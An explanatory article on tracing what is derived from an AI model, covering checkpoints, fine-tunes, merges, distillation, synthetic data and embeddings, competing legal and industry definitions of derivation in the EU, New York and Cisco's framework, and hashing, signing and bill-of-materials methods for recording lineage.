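# Tracking what is derived from an AI model: checkpoints, distilled models, synthetic data and embeddings

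## What a model leaves behind, and why anyone tracks it

Model lineage is the chain of descent that connects an AI model to the models and data it was made from, and to everything later made from it. Training and running a model produces many other files: copies saved during training, modified versions, smaller models trained on its outputs, datasets it generated, and numbers it computed while processing someone's text. A *controlled model* is one that only certain people may hold or use, because its owner or the law restricts it. The other files matter most when the original is controlled, because restricting the original achieves little if a near-copy is left on a shared drive.

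A *derived artifact* is any file or model whose content depends on a given model's weights, outputs or internal states. Lawyers and engineers dispute how much dependence should count, but the broad definition is the safer starting point. There are many of these artifacts. *Spanner* (2026), a paper on measuring descent from weights, counted 3,265,679 models on Hugging Face, the biggest public site for sharing models, on 23 November 2026. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) points out that companies and research laboratories hold many more in private.

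### Weights and checkpoints

A language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in a text. The program is short and often public. Models differ in their *weights*, also called parameters, which are billions of numbers, arranged in matrices, that the program combines with the input to make a prediction. These numbers make up most of a model's size on disk. At the usual two bytes each, a little over seven billion weights take up roughly 15 gigabytes.

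Training sets the weights through a long series of small corrections. In each step, the model makes predictions on a batch of text, a formula scores how wrong they were (the loss), and a backward pass works out which way each weight should move to lower the loss. An optimizer then moves the weights. Adam, a widely used optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight to steady its corrections, and it usually works from a more precise master copy of the weights. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) counts two bytes per parameter for the working weights and twelve more for the master copy and the averages.

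A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training, often with the optimizer's state. A checkpoint that includes this state takes up fourteen bytes per parameter, seven times the size of the weights alone, and lets a developer resume training exactly. Developers save checkpoints mainly because hardware fails. Han and colleagues report that 419 of the 466 interruptions during 54 days of Llama 3 training at Meta were unexpected failures.

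A checkpoint is rarely one file in one place, because large training runs spread the weights over many machines and each machine saves its own piece. The system that Han and colleagues built keeps frequent small updates in each machine's own memory and in a neighbouring machine's, and sends full copies to remote storage less often. It clears the memory copies once the remote copy is safe, but an inventory of the remote storage alone would still miss some of what exists at a given moment. Checkpoints also vary in what they contain. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a system that saves the 32-bit master weights and the optimizer state and rebuilds the 16-bit working weights when a run restarts.

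Some developers publish the whole series of checkpoints. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) lists 154 public checkpoints for each of the larger models in Pythia, a family released for research. Eleven are from the first 512 steps, and the rest are from every thousandth step up to step 143,000. *OLMo* (2024) reports that the developers of the first OLMo models released more than 500 checkpoints.

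### Versions made by changing the weights

*Fine-tuning* trains a finished model's weights further on new data. It produces a complete new set of weights, the same size as the parent's. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, stress that a flaw in the parent can pass to the child, but nothing in the child affects the parent.

A *low-rank adapter* is a smaller substitute for a full set of fine-tuned weights. The developer freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices, U and V, whose product is a correction to one large matrix W, so that the adapted model computes with W + UV. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 32 (the width of the thin matrices) holds 262,144, one sixty-fourth as many. The adapter file contains none of the original weights and is useless without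 them. A developer can also add the correction to W permanently, as *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) did with rank-32 adapters, and the result looks like any other full set of weights.

*Quantization* stores the same weights with fewer bits each. In *modelDNA*, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) worked with a 4.4-gigabyte, 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B, which has seven billion weights. The rounding loses information, and converting the file back to 16 bits does not recover it. *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) puts the relative error at about 0.1 to 0.3 per cent for each round of unpacking, changing and repacking.

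*Merging* combines the weights of two or more models without any training. In the simplest case, each number in the merged model is a weighted average of the numbers in the same position in its parents, so a merge of models P and Q is aP + (1 − a)Q for some fraction a. Bin Adil and Aamir note that the common methods all come close to this, and the parents are usually fine-tunes of one shared base. The merged file is an ordinary set of weights with more than one parent.

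Developers routinely fine-tune models, train adapters for them, quantize them and merge them. In February 2026, Wei, Kang and colleagues counted 243,502 fine-tuned models, 270,177 adapters, 124,908 quantized models and 14,455 merges with a declared parent model on Hugging Face (*Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, 2026).

### What outputs and internal states become

In *distillation*, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The outputs may be plain text or the probabilities the teacher assigned to each possible next token. The developer stores the student's own weights, which can differ from the teacher's in number and arrangement. Because distillation doesn't directly copy any of the teacher's weights, Bin Adil and Aamir treat it as undetectable by any comparison of weights.

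*Synthetic data* is training data that a model wrote, labelled or scored. It is stored as text, sometimes with labels or scores attached, and the format need not identify the model involved. It overlaps with distillation, since a student's training set is synthetic data too. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by purpose and keeps "distillation" for training meant to make one model mimic another. By volume, most of the influence of one model on another now comes through synthetic data. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) verified 1,654 dependencies behind four model releases. Of these, 350 involved generating, filtering or otherwise processing training data, and 28 involved inherited weights.

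An *embedding* is a fixed-length list of numbers that a model computes to represent a text, image or other input. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so a search service can embed its documents once, embed each query as it arrives, and return the nearest matches. An embedding store holds these lists with an identifier for each document, and often the document itself. The lists for ten million documents, at 1,024 four-byte numbers each, take up about 41 gigabytes. Lists can be meaningfully compared only with others from the same model, so replacing the model requires recomputing the whole store.

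*Cached activations* are saved internal states that a model computed for a particular input. The most common kind is the key-value cache. As a model processes a text, each of its layers produces two lists of numbers per token, a key and a value. The model uses them again for every later token, so storing them avoids recomputing them. A model with 32 layers and 1,024 two-byte numbers in each list produces 131,072 bytes per token, or about 1.3 gigabytes for a document of 10,000 tokens. Most of this data stays only briefly in a processor's memory, but some services write it to disk to reuse when the same long prompt is sent again, and researchers save activations to study them.

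### One model and its descendants

Suppose a laboratory trains a controlled model M with 70 billion weights. It saves 200 checkpoints during training, each with optimizer state. Each checkpoint takes up 980 gigabytes, so the full set takes up 196 terabytes. Its staff then make a fine-tune F, a merge G, a student S, a synthetic dataset D, an embedding store E and a cache of activations A. Meanwhile, an outside company pays for API access to M, collects its answers, and trains a model X on them.

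| Artifact | Direct parents | What is on disk |
|---|---|---|
| 200 checkpoints | M | Weights and optimizer state, in pieces |
| F, a fine-tune | M | A full set of weights |
| G, a merge | F and an outside model | A full set of weights |
| S, a student | M, through its answers | A smaller set of weights |
| D, a synthetic dataset | M | Text |
| E, an embedding store | M and the laboratory's documents | Lists of numbers with document identifiers |
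| A, a cache of activations | M and its users' prompts | Keys and values for each token |
| X, the outside company's model | M, through purchased answers | A full set of weights |

This is a *lineage graph*: the artifacts are its nodes, and an arrow runs from each parent to whatever someone made from it. M's *descendants* are all the nodes a reader can reach by following arrows from M, 207 in total. Arrows lead straight from M to all of them except G, which lies two steps away through F. G also has a parent that M's owner does not own, so a second party may have its own claims on the file. (The example assumes that the outside model matches F in shape, or the averaging would not work.)

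M here stands for the model over its whole training run. If M meant only the finished weights, the earlier checkpoints would count as ancestors, and a search for descendants would miss nearly all 200 checkpoints.

*Provenance* is the history of an artifact: what it was made from, how and by whom. *Custody* means knowing where every copy and derived artifact is and who can reach it, and being able to act on that knowledge. Either can exist without the other. A well-documented model that anyone can download has clear provenance, but nobody has custody of it. A laboratory may have custody of a dataset on its own servers without knowing which model generated it. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for policy. Rules about remote access or data leaks depend on who hosts and updates a system, while rules about inherited vulnerabilities depend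 on where its weights and training data came from.

### Looking back and looking forward

An investigator can trace the graph backward from an artifact to find what it was made from, or forward from a model to find what was made from it. *In-Memory Indexing and Querying of Provenance in Data Preparation Pipelines* (2025) treats these as separate kinds of query. On a complete graph, neither is harder in principle because both follow the same arrows, but nobody has a complete graph of AI models.

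Ogawa and colleagues give three practical reasons to trace a model's ancestry: checking that a contractor fine-tuned the model it was hired to fine-tune, confirming that a model complies with its ancestors' licences, and finding flaws that a parent may have passed on. Hong and colleagues cite an example of such a flaw from the technical report for Claude 4, whose developers found that they had accidentally trained it on text containing Claude 3's fabrications and that it repeated them.

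Tracing a model's ancestry is laborious even for the most open models. Hong and colleagues traced 681 artifacts and more than 1,350 dependencies by hand for Olmo 3, whose developers at the Allen Institute for AI publish their data and code. The Olmo team had avoided building directly on Meta's Llama models because of their licence, yet a Llama model several steps back had rewritten some of the maths prompts. Adhikesaven and colleagues automated the search with an AI agent and found chains up to eight steps long, some unknown to the original developers. Their graphs cover only declared links, so the true ancestry is probably larger.

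Still, someone tracing an artifact's origins has the artifact itself. Its list of ancestors stopped growing once it was made, and at least one party, the maker, was present at the time.

Someone tracing a model's descendants has none of these advantages. New descendants can appear after the search ends, and if anyone keeps records of them, it is the people who make them. On Hugging Face, the maker of a derived model names its parent on the model's description page, as Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation explains, and the site compiles its lists of derivatives from those entries. If the maker leaves the field blank, the model is missing from the list. Wei and colleagues could recover a parent for 750,495 of 2,556,240 models, about 29 per cent. Some of the others have no parent, but the records do not show how many.

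In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) ran a forward search from 16,977 models that a security scanner had flagged. They searched public code for the models' exact names and followed the declared-parent tags on Hugging Face. They found 419 fine-tuned derivatives, 185 software packages and more than 1,200 running applications. One sentiment classifier had 24 fine-tunes and appeared in 82 applications. These figures are lower bounds, because the search would have missed developers who renamed a flagged model or used it in a private project.

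With good records, ideally signed ones made as each file was created, the laboratory that owns M can list 206 of the 207 descendants from its own systems. It can't list X, because its invoices show that the outside company bought answers but not what the company did with them. If the company has since fine-tuned X, the laboratory can't trace those models either, because it has no record linking X to M.

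Three claims rest on this evidence. A developer ordered by a regulator or court to destroy M makes the *deletion* claim, that M and whatever else the order covers are gone. M's owner makes the *access-control* claim to customers and governments, that only permitted people can reach M or the derivatives that fall under its restrictions. The *accountability* claim usually comes from a rights holder, a regulator or an injured user, who says that a particular artifact descends from M and that a particular party must answer for it. The deletion and access-control claims need a complete forward search, at least for the artifacts they cover, and one forgotten checkpoint can defeat either. An accountability claim can succeed with a single path from M to the artifact, if the evidence for every step holds up.

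## When one artifact counts as derived from another

Listing M's descendants, or proving a path from M to a single artifact, requires a rule for which steps count. Nobody disputes that a fine-tune derives from its parent, but published rules differ on much else. A strict rule counts only descent through a model's trained weights, while a broad one counts any causal contribution, however small. Lawmakers in the European Union and New York have instead set thresholds, mostly based on computing power.

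These rules lead to different results in four awkward cases involving the laboratory's model M. In the first, a developer merges M with an unrelated model of the same shape, taking 1 per cent of each parameter's value from M. In the second, a developer trains a model on millions of documents, one of which is an answer that M wrote. In the third, a developer pays people to write answers, has M score them, and trains a model on the best. In the fourth, another laboratory trains a model from scratch but uses M's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

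| Case | Descent of weights | Any contribution | A threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge with 1% of M | Derived, because merging counts at any fraction | Derived | Independent at most cut-offs |
| Trained on one of M's answers | Independent | Derived | Independent |
| Trained on answers that M scored | Independent | Derived | Depends on how much the scores changed |
| Shares M's tokenizer | Independent | Independent, unless M helped to build the tokenizer | Independent, unless the measure includes tokenizers |

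### Descent through weights

In 2026 Cisco, a maker of networking and security equipment, published the *Model Provenance Constitution*, a detailed definition of derivation between models. Its security researchers had found that reviewers could label the same pair of models "related" or "independent" and give respectable reasons either way. That leaves a company unsure whether a model it has installed inherits a known flaw or a licence condition. The Constitution counts two models as related only when a chain of cause and effect links their trained weights. Any one of five conditions is enough:

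- **Direct descent:** training started from an already trained checkpoint, as it did for the fine-tune F.
- **Indirect descent:** the developer distilled the model from a teacher.
- **Mechanical transformation:** someone quantized, merged or converted the weights, or pruned them (removed the least useful ones).
- **Identity:** the two files match byte for byte.
- **Transitivity:** any sequence of these steps connects the models. The merge G therefore links to M through F.

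Cisco also lists nine ways these links arise in practice. Six are familiar: copying or reformatting, fine-tuning, distillation, quantization and other compression, adapters, and merging. The other three are continued pretraining, which resumes the first and most general stage of training on more text; changing a model's vocabulary while keeping its other weights; and changing a model's structure while carrying weights over.

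Eight exclusions cover pairs that look related but have no weight-derivation chain between them. Llama-2 and Open LLaMA share an architecture and a tokenizer, but separate teams trained them from scratch. Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B are different sizes in the same family. T5 and mT5 share part of a name but were trained separately on different text. Two training runs may start from the same random seed. The other four exclusions are matching dimensions, a shared vocabulary, a shared training objective, and designs that different teams arrived at independently. A small model pruned or distilled from its larger sibling would still count as derived, because the exclusions apply only where no such chain exists.

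Cisco defends this narrow rule on practical grounds. If a shared architecture were enough, a licence on one model would cover every model built to the same design, and auditors would face too many false alarms. The rule works well for the tokenizer, which contains none of M's weights. It works less well for the 1 per cent merge, which gets the same label as an exact copy of M, although such a small share of an unrelated model's weights would probably only slightly disturb the merged model. The label records how someone made the file but doesn't establish whether the file inherited anything that matters.

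The Constitution also covers only models. Of M's 207 descendants, the synthetic dataset D, the embedding store E and the cache A fall outside it, so whoever has custody of M needs another rule for them.

When the evidence for a link is unclear, Cisco's default label is "independent". Its reasoning is that a false link can lead directly to a licensing accusation or an incident notice, while manual review, licence audits and forensic work may still catch a missed one. This is sensible for a party about to accuse another. A laboratory that must delete M or restrict access to it needs the opposite default, because if it misses a descendant, it has failed to do so. Later checks are also less reliable than they seem, since an auditor who applies the same default to the same unclear evidence will miss the same link.

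### Distillation and synthetic data

The definition is hardest to defend in how it treats model outputs. Chang and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the Constitution, explain that formal distillation creates a provenance link but training on synthetic data alone currently does not. They put synthetic data, labels, critiques and reward signals (scores that steer training) in a separate category called "model-mediated training influence".

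Distillation copies no weights, however. Once Cisco accepts that a model can be derived from a teacher through the teacher's outputs, it can't exclude other outputs on the grounds that no weights were copied. The distinction has to rest on something else, most obviously the form of the output, the purpose of the training or the amount of material.

Form looks promising at first. In the classic method, the student learns from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next token, whereas synthetic data is finished text. But the text is a sample from those same probabilities. Suppose that at some point M gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" a probability of 0.3, and that the student's own probabilities are q(yes) and q(no). Distillation on probabilities adjusts the student to reduce this quantity:

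−0.7 log q(yes) − 0.3 log q(no)

Training on M's text uses one sampled word at a time, reducing −log q(yes) when M wrote "yes" and −log q(no) when M wrote "no". M writes "yes" seven times in ten, so the average over many samples is the formula above. If nobody filters the text or changes M's sampling settings, both methods train the student towards the same result, though training on text is noisier.

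Scoring a student model's answers can also be distillation in the formal sense. In one variant, the student writes an answer and the teacher supplies the probability it would have given to each token. If the teacher instead gives each finished answer a single mark out of ten, far less information passes to the student, and Cisco's label changes to "independent".

Hong and colleagues use the developer's purpose to decide whether one artifact is derived from another. This matches how engineers talk, but two developers could run the same training on the same text for different reasons and produce identical files, only one of which would count as derived from M. An investigator could tell which one only from records or testimony about what the developers intended. The test therefore fits poorly with Cisco's aim that different reviewers assign the same labels.

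A test based on how much of the training data M wrote works well at the extremes. One answer among millions of documents is too little to count, and a training set written entirely by M is surely enough. For cases in between, someone has to define derivation by choosing a numerical threshold.

Some of the disputed cases matter commercially. In testimony to a US Senate committee, Toner (2026) defined distillation as prompting a model for outputs that can serve as another model's training data. By that definition, most training on synthetic text is distillation. Toner was describing a report by Anthropic that three Chinese firms, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had generated more than 16 million exchanges through over 24,000 accounts. If a firm trained a model on such answers as plain text, the model would count as distilled under Toner's definition but as independent under a strict reading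 of "formal distillation".

The student S and the outside company's model X, both trained on M's answers, raise the same problem. If the test is purpose, S is a descendant of M, but X may not be, depending on what the company wanted. A developer with full records can apply any convention, but an outsider with only the finished weights can't recover the purpose. The form of the output also makes too little difference to justify a firm distinction. Cisco concedes part of this, saying that synthetic-data pipelines "blur the line between knowledge transfer and original training", and promises revisions.

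### When every contribution counts

Counting every causal contribution avoids the problem. Under this rule, an artifact is derived from M if it would have been different without M, whether the influence came through weights, text or scores. A single answer from M in a training set is enough to make the trained model derived, because training on it changes the weights at least slightly. US deletion orders that cover models built "in whole or in part" from unlawful data come close to this rule. The rule also covers D, E and A, and it prevents disputes about what "formal" distillation means.

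The trouble is that it may cover almost everything. The argument runs as follows:

1. Derivation is transitive: if Q derives from P, and P derives from M, then Q derives from M.
2. Any contribution counts, however small.
3. Most recent models learned partly from text that other models wrote.
4. So nearly every model derives from nearly every other.

The conclusion goes too far. A model can't derive from one that did not yet exist, so the argument can show at most that recent models derive from earlier ones. The argument also depends on models drawing on a common pool of text. If each developer used only its own older models to write training data, there would be many separate lineages. The web is something like a common pool, since people post popular models' answers there and developers collect them. A more careful conclusion is that most recent models derive from whichever earlier models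 wrote a lot of public text, which still makes "derived from M" nearly uninformative when M is a popular chatbot.

Derivation is not reliably transitive. Suppose that one of M's answers enters the training set of a model P, and that P's developer then uses P to choose web pages for training Q. The answer shifts P's weights slightly but doesn't change which pages P chooses. P would have been different without M, and Q would have been different without P, yet Q is bit for bit what it would have been without M. A lineage graph is transitive by construction, so a path from M to Q shows only that M could have influenced Q, not that it did.

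The premise most people would give up is that any contribution counts. One way to do this is to admit only certain kinds of contribution, as Cisco does. The line between distillation and synthetic data matters so much in the Constitution because its fifth condition makes derivation transitive. If synthetic data also counted, every widely used text generator would have a vast number of descendants. Excluding it keeps the definition usable, even though the difference between distillation and synthetic data is hard to state.

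Another way is to require a minimum contribution, but then derivation is no longer transitive. Suppose a chain of merges starts with M, and each merge mixes the previous model in equal parts with an unrelated one. M's share is 1.6 per cent after six merges and 0.8 per cent after seven. With a cut-off of 1 per cent, each model derives from its immediate parent, but the seventh doesn't derive from M. Anyone who adopts such a rule has to decide whether to apply it to each step or to the whole path. If it applies to the whole path, developers who don't want their model to count as derived from M can add merges until M's share falls below the cut-off.

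There is good evidence that models commonly learn from each other's text. Adhikesaven and colleagues found far more dependencies through training data than through inherited weights, though their finding covers only four releases. Chang and colleagues cite NVIDIA's own documentation that it used Alibaba's Qwen models in synthetic-data pipelines. They also compared NVIDIA's Nemotron models that have no Qwen weights with Qwen by fingerprint, and warn that even these may have learned from Qwen's text or used other models as judges. LawAI, a think tank on AI law, quotes the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios calling legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models. This evidence doesn't show what share of a typical training set was written by models, and text collected from the web seldom identifies the model that wrote it.

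The broad rule is still useful for deciding what to write down. A laboratory can record every contribution that M makes inside its own systems, including the kind and amount, and let later readers decide which ones matter for a licence or a deletion order. Chang and colleagues propose something similar for the whole supply chain. They would record a model's weight descent separately from its data sources, the influence of other models on its training, and its current operator. Separate records work better than one yes-or-no label because a security team looking for an inherited flaw and a lawyer reading a licence need different parts of the record.

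### Thresholds, and the European one-third rule

A threshold makes it possible to decide whether an artifact is derived without tracing every influence, but the choice of what to measure matters more than the cutoff. Similarity between weights is convenient to measure but detects only some kinds of derivation. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) reports that Cisco's tool for comparing weights correctly rejected every unrelated pair that shared a tokenizer. It misclassified 4 of 111 pairs, all involving drastic changes, such as distilling a 12-layer model into one with 4 layers. Cisco's own definition counts that smaller model as derived, even though its tool failed to detect the relationship. Similar capability is also insufficient evidence on its own, since two teams can reach the same level of skill independently.

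The EU's AI Act places duties on the *provider* of a general-purpose model, and in July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself. As quoted by PYMNTS, they require "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the modification must use more than one-third of the original model's training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) describes this as a presumption within a case-by-case assessment, so the threshold is less rigid than the FAQ makes it look.

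One-third is a high threshold. Suppose the laboratory trained M's 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. At the common estimate of six operations per weight per token, that took 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. An outside company that fine-tunes M on a billion tokens uses 4.2 × 10²⁰, and would have to do 5,000 times as much training to reach a third of M's total. The Commission intended this. According to its FAQ, most fine-tuning and adaptation should not bring a provider's obligations.

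According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the threshold applies only to downstream companies. Anything the original provider later does to its own model, including fine-tuning, is part of that model's life cycle and never creates a new model. The laboratory's fine-tune F therefore still counts as M under this rule. If an outside company had used enough compute to make an identical file, the file would count as a new model and the company as its provider, but the company's duties would cover only the modification.

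This makes the one-third rule a poor test of descent, which the Commission did not design it to be. A company that crosses the threshold becomes responsible for part of its modified model, but that model still descends from M. Of the four awkward cases, only the merge uses M's weights, and merging takes far too little compute to approach the threshold. The rule also fits students such as S and X poorly, because their developers trained separate weights. Each modification in a series can stay under the threshold even if the total is well over it. If three companies changed M in turn, each using 30 per cent of M's original compute, they would use 90 per cent in total, and the Commission would have to rely on the broader test of significant change.

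### New York's distillation clause

New York tried to write distillation directly into law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 19 December 2025, imposed safety duties on developers of the most powerful models. It defined a "frontier model" as either a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or a model "produced by applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model" of that kind, if its own compute cost exceeded $5 million.

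The act defined knowledge distillation as "any supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". Training on plain text could therefore qualify, so the act didn't need Cisco's distinction between formal distillation and synthetic data. But the student had to be smaller than its teacher and about as capable, which excludes a model trained on one of M's answers. The teacher also had to be a frontier model under the 10²⁶ test, so the definition didn't extend to a student of a student, or to any later model in the chain. The scoring case is harder to classify, because training on the best-scored answers is supervised learning, but using the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning probably isn't.

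An earlier draft had no $5 million floor. A commenter on a post by the blogger Zvi explained that without one, a hedge fund with large specialised models of its own could have been covered because an intern spent a few hundred dollars distilling a big open model.

However, the floor excluded many distilled models. "Compute cost" covered only the final training run at average cloud prices, not what a developer paid to generate or buy the teacher's answers. Suppose a processor costs $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Training a student with seven billion weights on 15 trillion tokens would cost about $875,000, and one with 70 billion weights about $8.75 million. Only the larger student would have counted as a frontier model, even if the smaller one closely matched its teacher.

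Hochul had signed the act on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendment, which she signed on 27 March 2026, removed the distillation clause. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed the old article and defined a frontier model by the 10²⁶ threshold alone. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* describes the new definition as taken nearly word for word from California's law. The new definition takes effect on 1 January 2027.

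The reasons on record are about the bill as a whole. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's signing memo, in which she objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, welcomed the alignment with California because it would reduce the patchwork of state rules that companies face. The closest thing to an objection on derivation came earlier, when the AI Alliance (2025), an association of open-source developers, warned that startups could lose access to open models if developers faced obligations for building "AI derived from frontier models".

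Lapowsky, in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, reported that the clause was meant to reach companies such as DeepSeek, and quoted an unnamed source on its removal: "They just let China off the hook." That probably overstates what the clause would have done. The act's duties applied only to a "large developer", one that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A company whose only frontier model was an $8.75 million student would have had no duties under the act. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) judged that both versions covered the most advanced developers.

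New York's amended law still traces derivation through weights. Its count of operations includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material change a developer makes to an earlier model. If a model took 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations to train and fine-tuning adds 2 × 10²⁴, the total passes 10²⁶ and the result is a frontier model. In Europe, the same fine-tuning would be about 2 per cent of the original compute, far below the one-third threshold. It is less clear whether an outside company that did only the fine-tuning would be a "frontier developer" in New York, because that definition refers to the computing power the person used.

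The operations used to train a teacher model are not counted toward those of a student distilled from it. The 70-billion-weight student in the cost example took 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about a sixteenth of New York's threshold, so the amended law would not cover it even if all its training text came from a frontier model.

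## Recording lineage as artifacts are made

A laboratory can apply any rule for what counts as derived from M only if someone recorded each step when it happened. Most techniques for recording these steps come from software security, where companies want to know which source code and server produced a program before they install it. Training a model resembles building a program in that a job reads some files and writes others, but the files are much bigger and training leaves many more intermediate copies.

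### Building the record

The basic tool is a *cryptographic hash*, a function that turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. Nobody has published a way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

Suppose the laboratory's staff are about to make the fine-tune F from M. A careful system records the job in four steps:

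1. It hashes every file that the job will read, here M's weights and the fine-tuning data.
2. For each artifact, it puts the hashes in a list, the *manifest*, and then hashes the manifest. This root hash becomes the artifact's name.
3. When the job ends, it hashes F's files in the same way and writes a log entry containing the root hashes of the inputs and outputs, the version of the code, the settings and the time.
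4. It signs the entry with a private key. Anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature.

A program can then build the lineage graph by matching root hashes across entries. If F's root hash is an output in this entry and an input in the entry for the merge G, there is a path from M through F to G. Renaming or moving F's files doesn't break the path, because the root hash depends only on their contents.

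However, a hash contains no information about ancestry. The hash of a quantized copy of F is as different from F's hash as an unrelated file's would be, so only the log entry connects the two. Even harmless changes need an entry, because the root hash changes if an engineer converts F to another file format or saves the same weights in sixteen pieces instead of eight.

Software engineers already have standard formats for these entries. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines a statement with two main parts, a subject that lists artifacts with their hashes and a predicate that contains the claim about them. SLSA's *Software attestations* describes the signed envelope around the statement. The signature identifies the person or system making the claim. A signed statement is called an *attestation*. The attestation for F would have F's hash in its subject and the job's inputs, code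 and settings in its predicate.

Signing each entry doesn't stop someone from deleting one. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a training ledger that makes deletions visible by including the previous hash in each new one:

h_t = SHA-256(h_{t−1} ‖ entry_t)

The symbol ‖ means joining two strings end to end. Each entry contains the step number, the identifiers of the documents in that step's batch, test results, and a commitment to the updated weights (a short value against which the weights can later be checked). If someone alters entry 50 in a chain of 200, all the hashes from h₅₀ to h₂₀₀ change. An auditor who already has the final hash can replay the chain and detect the change. But if the auditor gets the hash only at the end, whoever runs the ledger could have altered entries and recomputed the hashes before then. One remedy is to publish signatures as they are made. Google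 (2025) describes Sigstore, a set of open-source signing tools that uses a public log anyone can audit.

### Trackers, signatures and bills of materials

Researchers often already have a partial lineage graph in an *experiment tracker*, a service that logs the settings and results of training runs. NVIDIA's *Artifact Lineage & W&B Integration* describes how the company uses one, Weights & Biases, in the pipeline for its Nemotron models. The pipeline's three stages are pretraining, instruction fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning. Each stage reads a dataset and writes a model, and the later two also read the previous stage's model. A user can open the final model in the tracker and follow the graph back to the original data.

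This graph depends on staff using the tracker consistently. A developer who defines a new kind of artifact has to write a function that declares its inputs. Large files can stay in shared storage, with only a reference in the tracker, so anyone with access to that storage can copy a checkpoint without recording the copy in the graph. Labels such as "latest" point to different versions over time, and NVIDIA advises using explicit version numbers.

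Outsiders need something they can check without access to the laboratory's tracker. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. An OMS signature is a separate file that lists the hash of every file in a model and digitally signs the whole list. A publisher can sign with its own key or certificate, or use Sigstore, which ties a short-lived certificate to a login. The recipient checks the signature, hashes the files on disk and compares the results with the list.

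The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, recommends OMS in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025). It advises hashing large models file by file, and the largest in smaller portions, so that many processors can share the work. It also reports that NVIDIA has signed every model published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025.

An OMS signature alone doesn't show how the publisher made the model. A provenance attestation records this, and the main standard for such attestations is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). Its format includes a list of what a build used, but the list need not be complete. The developer ralphbean, in *Relationship between resolvedDependencies and an SBOM?*, quotes the specification: "Completeness is best effort, at least through SLSA Build L3." Level 3 is currently SLSA's highest level of build security, so even a build at that level can omit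 a parent model from the list without breaking this rule.

A *bill of materials* lists the components of a piece of software, and newer versions also cover models and datasets. The two main formats are SPDX and CycloneDX. CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* gives an example for an invented text-to-speech model. The example names the base model as an ancestor and lists the training dataset as a component. It identifies the ancestor by name, version and web links, but not by hash, so a reader has to trust that the links still lead to the model the developer used.

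In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the G7's first guidance on what these documents should contain for AI. The voluntary guidance lists the model's hash, the document author's signature, and the origin of each dataset, including how the developer created any synthetic data. Lineage is part of the model's general description, alongside its capabilities and limitations. It can cover models used for fine-tuning or distillation and "known derivative models", which would help a forward search. But a program will struggle to search a description in ordinary prose. The guidance has no element for checkpoints or cached activations, probably because it covers systems that people use rather than what their developers left in storage.

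It is unclear how many developers produce accurate bills of materials. Before the G7 guidance, the Linux Foundation reported in SPDX's *Implementing an AI BOM* (2024) that adoption was slow and that many of the existing documents were incomplete or inaccurate.

### When someone changes a signed model

Fine-tuning a signed model produces new files that the original signature doesn't cover. Developers in the Sigstore project are still discussing how a parent model's signature and other documents should relate to those of its child after fine-tuning, quantization, distillation, compression or merging.

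The current proposal keeps the parent and child models' signatures independent. The system making the child may verify the parent's signature before it starts, but the child's signature covers only the child's files. The parent belongs in the child's bill of materials, since both SPDX and CycloneDX have fields for ancestors and descendants. There is less agreement about provenance attestations. The proposal would keep these independent too. Others argue that the parent is an input like any software library, so the child's attestation should list it as a dependency.

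SLSA doesn't settle this, because an artifact's level doesn't reflect the levels of its dependencies. Under a draft extension in SLSA's *Dependency Provenance*, an organisation would sign a statement that it had admitted a particular outside artifact, with a reference to any build provenance it had verified. A reader could then check the chain across two organisations.

*OMS model signature and other attestations*, by ralphbean, argues that a model's signature shouldn't cover the other attestations published with it. Security scans and audits accumulate after release, and each addition to a shared file would invalidate a signature covering that file. But if the signature doesn't cover them, someone can remove an unwelcome attestation and the signature will still verify, so recipients have to reject models that lack the attestations they require.

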